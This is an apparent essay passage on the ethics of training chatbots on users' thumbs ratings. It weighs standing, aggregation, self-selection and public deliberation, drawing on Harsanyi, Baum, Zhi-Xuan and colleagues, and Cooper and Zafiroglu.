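Baum illustrates standing, or whose preferences count, with a self-driving car that can either go faster, which suits the people inside, or use less energy, which suits almost everyone else. One study he cites found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency by 13%. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants' choices, nobody outside it has standing. A chatbot trained on thumbs ratings has the same problem whenever an answer affects someone other than the person who asked.

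For aggregation, utilitarians can appeal to a theorem by Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. Let U₁, U₂ and so on measure how well an outcome satisfies each person's preferences. If every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system always prefers what everyone prefers, then the system must maximise a weighted sum:

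U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one.

A company that adds up thumbs ratings does something roughly similar with very different weights. It uses a click as a crude stand-in for U, and each person's weight is the number of clicks they give, so a user who never rates and a tenant both have a weight of zero.

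Seth Baum also points out that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because it needs some people's views before it can learn anything from them. But Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views only implicitly. A company may therefore decide whose views count while thinking it is only collecting feedback.

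### Evidence or votes?

Ratings can serve as evidence of what people want or as votes that give the winning option authority. A pollster who gets few answers from young people will give more weight to those who did answer, which usually makes the poll more accurate. An election official who did the same with ballots would be committing fraud, even if the result came closer to what the whole country wanted. An election has authority because people could take part on fair terms, and adjusting the count afterward can't make up for unfair terms.

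Baum distinguishes two reasons for following the views of society. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the other is that a crowd may give better answers than a single designer. He notes a tension between them, because judging whether the crowd's answers are better requires a standard from outside the crowd. So a company that treats ratings as evidence still has to decide whether they are evidence of enjoyment, accuracy, benefit to everyone affected, or something else.

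One of Baum's examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it and soon taught it obscenities. Microsoft had no good reason to object to the result if their messages were votes, but it was free to ignore them if they were evidence, because they mostly showed what amused a group of people who enjoyed corrupting a chatbot.

Meta treats its users' heart reactions as evidence. Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They recommend using predicted hearts to block new versions that users would like less, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. This is a sensible way to use an unrepresentative sample.

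A biased sample can be good evidence of users' preferences if the company corrects for the bias, but the correction doesn't give a vote to users who didn't rate. If a company gives one light user's rating nine times the normal weight, its estimate may improve, but the eight other people that rating represents still haven't had a say.

### Do rating users have a special stake?

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users, who have their own goals, contexts and values. They think a company should aim to make its model useful to the people who use it rather than to satisfy annotators. They don't put it this way, but users clearly have a stake in the model's usefulness that annotators lack.

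Users have a stake in the answers they get, which is a good reason to ask them as well as annotators. But silent users have just as much of a stake in their own answers, so this doesn't justify favoring users who rate. And if having a stake entitles people to a say, a tenant who might lose a home has a better claim than the landlord who asked the chatbot for an eviction letter.

An annotator's lack of a stake can also be an advantage. In several of the traditions Singer mentions, people judge an action as an impartial spectator would, and an annotator is closer to that position than a user who wants to win an argument with their sister. But the annotator doesn't represent the sister either, and has only the user's account of the quarrel.

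A company could reply that it serves its customers, much as a solicitor serves a client, and that the law and its own safety rules protect everyone else. This is reasonable for most requests. If a user wants a shorter summary of a novel, nobody else has much at stake, and the user's opinion should usually decide what counts as a good answer. But an eviction letter also affects the tenant, whose protection depends on rules that hold even when users dislike them, and training on users' approval can weaken such rules.

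### Is silence a free abstention?

Another argument for relying on the users who rate is that anyone may rate a chatbot's responses, so people who don't have chosen to leave the decision to others. Voluntary elections work this way. An election is still valid when some people don't vote, and many nonvoters would object if officials guessed their votes.

But people can't abstain from something they don't know about. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, the most common reason for giving no feedback was not knowing about the option. A company could help by making the buttons obvious and telling everyone about them, but this would do nothing for people who don't use the chatbot.

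Users' ignorance of what a click does is harder to fix. Someone who ends a conversation with a heart may think they are only saying thank you, when they are also helping to train a model that millions of people use. Voters are often badly informed about the effects of their votes too, and democracies rightly let them vote anyway, but voters at least know that they are voting. A company could explain what ratings do in a notice beside the buttons, though people who read it might start rating strategically, for example by giving a thumbs-down to every answer from a version they dislike.

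People also have very unequal chances to rate a chatbot. Voters in an election each get one ballot, but heavy chatbot users get hundreds of chances to rate, and employees whose company has switched off the buttons get none. Because the company may keep and read a rated conversation, a user who discussed their health gives up more privacy by rating than one who asked for a recipe.

About 23% of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had faced a barrier to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, most often their language or internet connection. The survey was in English and online, so it probably missed many of the people with the worst barriers.

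Elections also have unequal access, since some people can't get time off work or have to queue for hours. Most people regard these as faults that officials should correct, so the comparison does little to defend thumbs ratings.

Even users who freely chose not to rate a chatbot would give up only their say in how it behaves, and their interests should still be considered. A government deciding where to build a hospital should count the sick people in a district whether or not they voted. A preference utilitarian likewise counts users who knowingly decline to rate. Some of these users may be happy to trust other people's judgement. Whether that trust is well placed depends on how similar their preferences are to those of the people who rate, which is an empirical question.

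### Do people who click care more?

Preference utilitarians give more weight to stronger preferences, so they should welcome a system that filters out people who barely care. Baum shows why strength matters with a voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Three people rank three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
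| Z | C | A | B |

If three people, X, Y and Z, are choosing among A, B and C, majority voting may produce no winner, because two can prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. Knowing how strongly each person feels can break the deadlock. If X and Y only slightly prefer B to C, while Z badly wants C, then C may be the best choice. If clicking a thumb takes a little effort, perhaps the people who bother have strong preferences, as Z does.

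A simple sum, similar to one in theories of voter turnout, casts doubt on this. A self-interested user has reason to click if

q × B + e > c,

where q is the chance that the click changes the chatbot, B is what the change is worth to the user, e is the satisfaction of expressing an opinion, and c is the cost of clicking. Suppose q is one in ten million and clicking takes two seconds of time that the user values at £10 an hour. The cost is about half a penny, so without e, the change would have to be worth about £56,000 to that user. Almost nobody has that much at stake, so what separates self-interested people who click from those who don't is mostly how much they enjoy expressing themselves.

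The best reply is that many people click partly to benefit others. If the same change were worth a penny to each of 500 million users, the click's expected benefit would be 50p, about 90 times its cost. Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents seem to have had this kind of motive, since those who left written comments mostly wanted to contribute to the development of AI. But a public-spirited user who likes long answers may still give them a thumbs-up.

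Users also don't always feel most strongly about what affects them most. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more reassuring. A thousand users enjoy this slightly, a benefit of 1 unit each, and 50 users put off seeing a doctor, a harm of 40 units each. A fifth of the first group click thumbs-up. Only one of the 50 clicks thumbs-down, because the others don't yet know that the delay has harmed them. The company receives 200 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down for a change that did twice as much harm as good.

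Clicks are a better guide when people can see the harm. If a chatbot deletes a week's work, its user will probably be furious and have good reason to be. A company could also ask users how much an answer mattered to them, which would reveal more than a click does. But users could exaggerate without penalty, and Baum points out that comparing the strength of different people's views is hard even when they are honest. Some people refuse to trade certain values against anything, and giving those values infinite weight would let one person overrule everyone else.

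### Public deliberation instead of ratings

Cooper and Zafiroglu think companies should stop focusing on users' preferences and start talking to the public about what chatbots are for. A thumbs rating comes from one person, who never hears what other users think and rarely gets an answer from the company. In public deliberation, people give reasons, listen to one another and may change their minds. People who have never used a chatbot can also take part.

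Companies have tried consulting the public on a small scale. OpenAI has funded research into what it calls democratic inputs to AI, and Anthropic has drafted principles for Claude through public deliberation. Meta has held community forums on rules for generative AI, and Google has organised discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the United States.

Cooper and Zafiroglu consider these efforts better than buttons but still too narrow, because participants comment on how a model should answer after the company has decided what to build. The company therefore keeps most of the power. Cooper and Zafiroglu would prefer lasting arrangements with groups and institutions that represent the people most likely to be affected, starting with workshops in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism. A tenants' association, for example, could ask whether a chatbot should draft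 eviction letters at all, which users cannot do by giving a thumbs-down.

Cooper and Zafiroglu support the proposal with an analysis of ChatGPT's interface and a survey, but not with a trial showing that deliberation produced a better chatbot. They also admit that the proposal will be hard to fund, to extend across regions without losing local relevance, and to turn into instructions developers can use. Baum adds that groups are prone to groupthink and favouring their own members.

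People who have time for workshops are self-selected, just as rating users are. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing participants by lot, as courts do with jurors, and by paying them and providing interpreters and childcare. Deliberation can therefore give people a fair chance to take part, which thumbs ratings don't. It can also include proxies for those who can't attend, such as children or animals, although someone has to choose the proxies.

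A company that wants agreement may also hurry people towards it. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that communities can have conflicts that discussion won't resolve, and that most of these experiments are based on the assumption that consensus is possible and desirable. For example, landlords and tenants may understand each other fully after a weekend of talks and still want different letters.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

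Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, whether those of one user or of humanity as a whole. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that these preferences shift with context and over time. They still consider preferences useful information about what matters to people.

One proposal is that a chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant helps with the user's goals, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard personal choice, and respects other people. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, the assistant might try to talk them out of it. The people affected should negotiate these standards, and each person should be able to accept the reasons for them. Philosophers call this approach contractualism.

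According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, companies already do something like this with paid annotators. An annotator who decides which of two answers is less harmful applies a standard rather than reporting a personal wish. Users who give thumbs ratings usually aren't asked to apply a standard. One user may mean "I enjoyed this" and another "this is what a good assistant should say", but the company receives the same click from both.

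The difference matters when an answer affects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. That would be good evidence of what users enjoy, but it wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should generate the stories. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. A company might also give priority to judgements about harm from the people most exposed to it, partly because they tend to know more about it.

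A preference utilitarian can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the standard that makes a decision right from the procedure for reaching it, and say that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal may do better in practice with other ways of combining views. If giving copyright holders a veto would satisfy more preferences in the long run than adding up users' ratings, a preference utilitarian should support the veto.

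Preference utilitarians and contractualists disagree mainly over whether many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. If 10,000 users had enjoyed the reassuring update instead of 1,000, their total gain would have been 10,000, against a loss of 2,000 for the 50 people who put off seeing a doctor. A preference utilitarian with no better option would have to approve the update. A contractualist could still object that each of the 50 has a strong complaint and no single user who enjoyed the update has a comparable one. Many people will side with the contractualist here. But protecting the person with the strongest complaint can cause a very large total loss if it denies thousands of others a smaller but still serious benefit.

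Contractualism also has a measurement problem. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards those people would hypothetically agree on. A company can't observe a hypothetical agreement any more than it can observe true preferences, so it could claim support it doesn't have. Actual negotiation avoids this problem but takes time, and the strongest parties may get the best terms.

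### A cheap signal of failure

Developers still need a quick and inexpensive way to find bad answers. A panel might take months to agree on a rule about flattery, and the company may update its chatbot several times before then. The company needs to know within a day if an update has broken how the chatbot displays equations. No panel could read more than a tiny fraction of the answers that users see.

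Neither proposal requires companies to remove the buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu accept that users' preferences help companies improve a model's performance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for more detailed feedback, such as audits by users. They also think training on preferences can be appropriate for limited tasks like planning a trip, buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily weigh cost against quality or time against comfort.

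A panel can set rules for a chatbot through deliberation, and ratings can help the company notice when an answer breaks one. For example, a panel that includes landlords and tenants might decide that a chatbot must never misstate a tenant's legal rights. If a landlord later notices such an error and clicks thumbs-down, the company can investigate it, whether or not that landlord is representative of other people.

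But the landlord may not notice the error, or may welcome it. A company that wants to hear about such letters needs a way for people who have never used its chatbot to complain. Even then, a tenant who gets a printed letter may not know that a chatbot wrote it, or which one.
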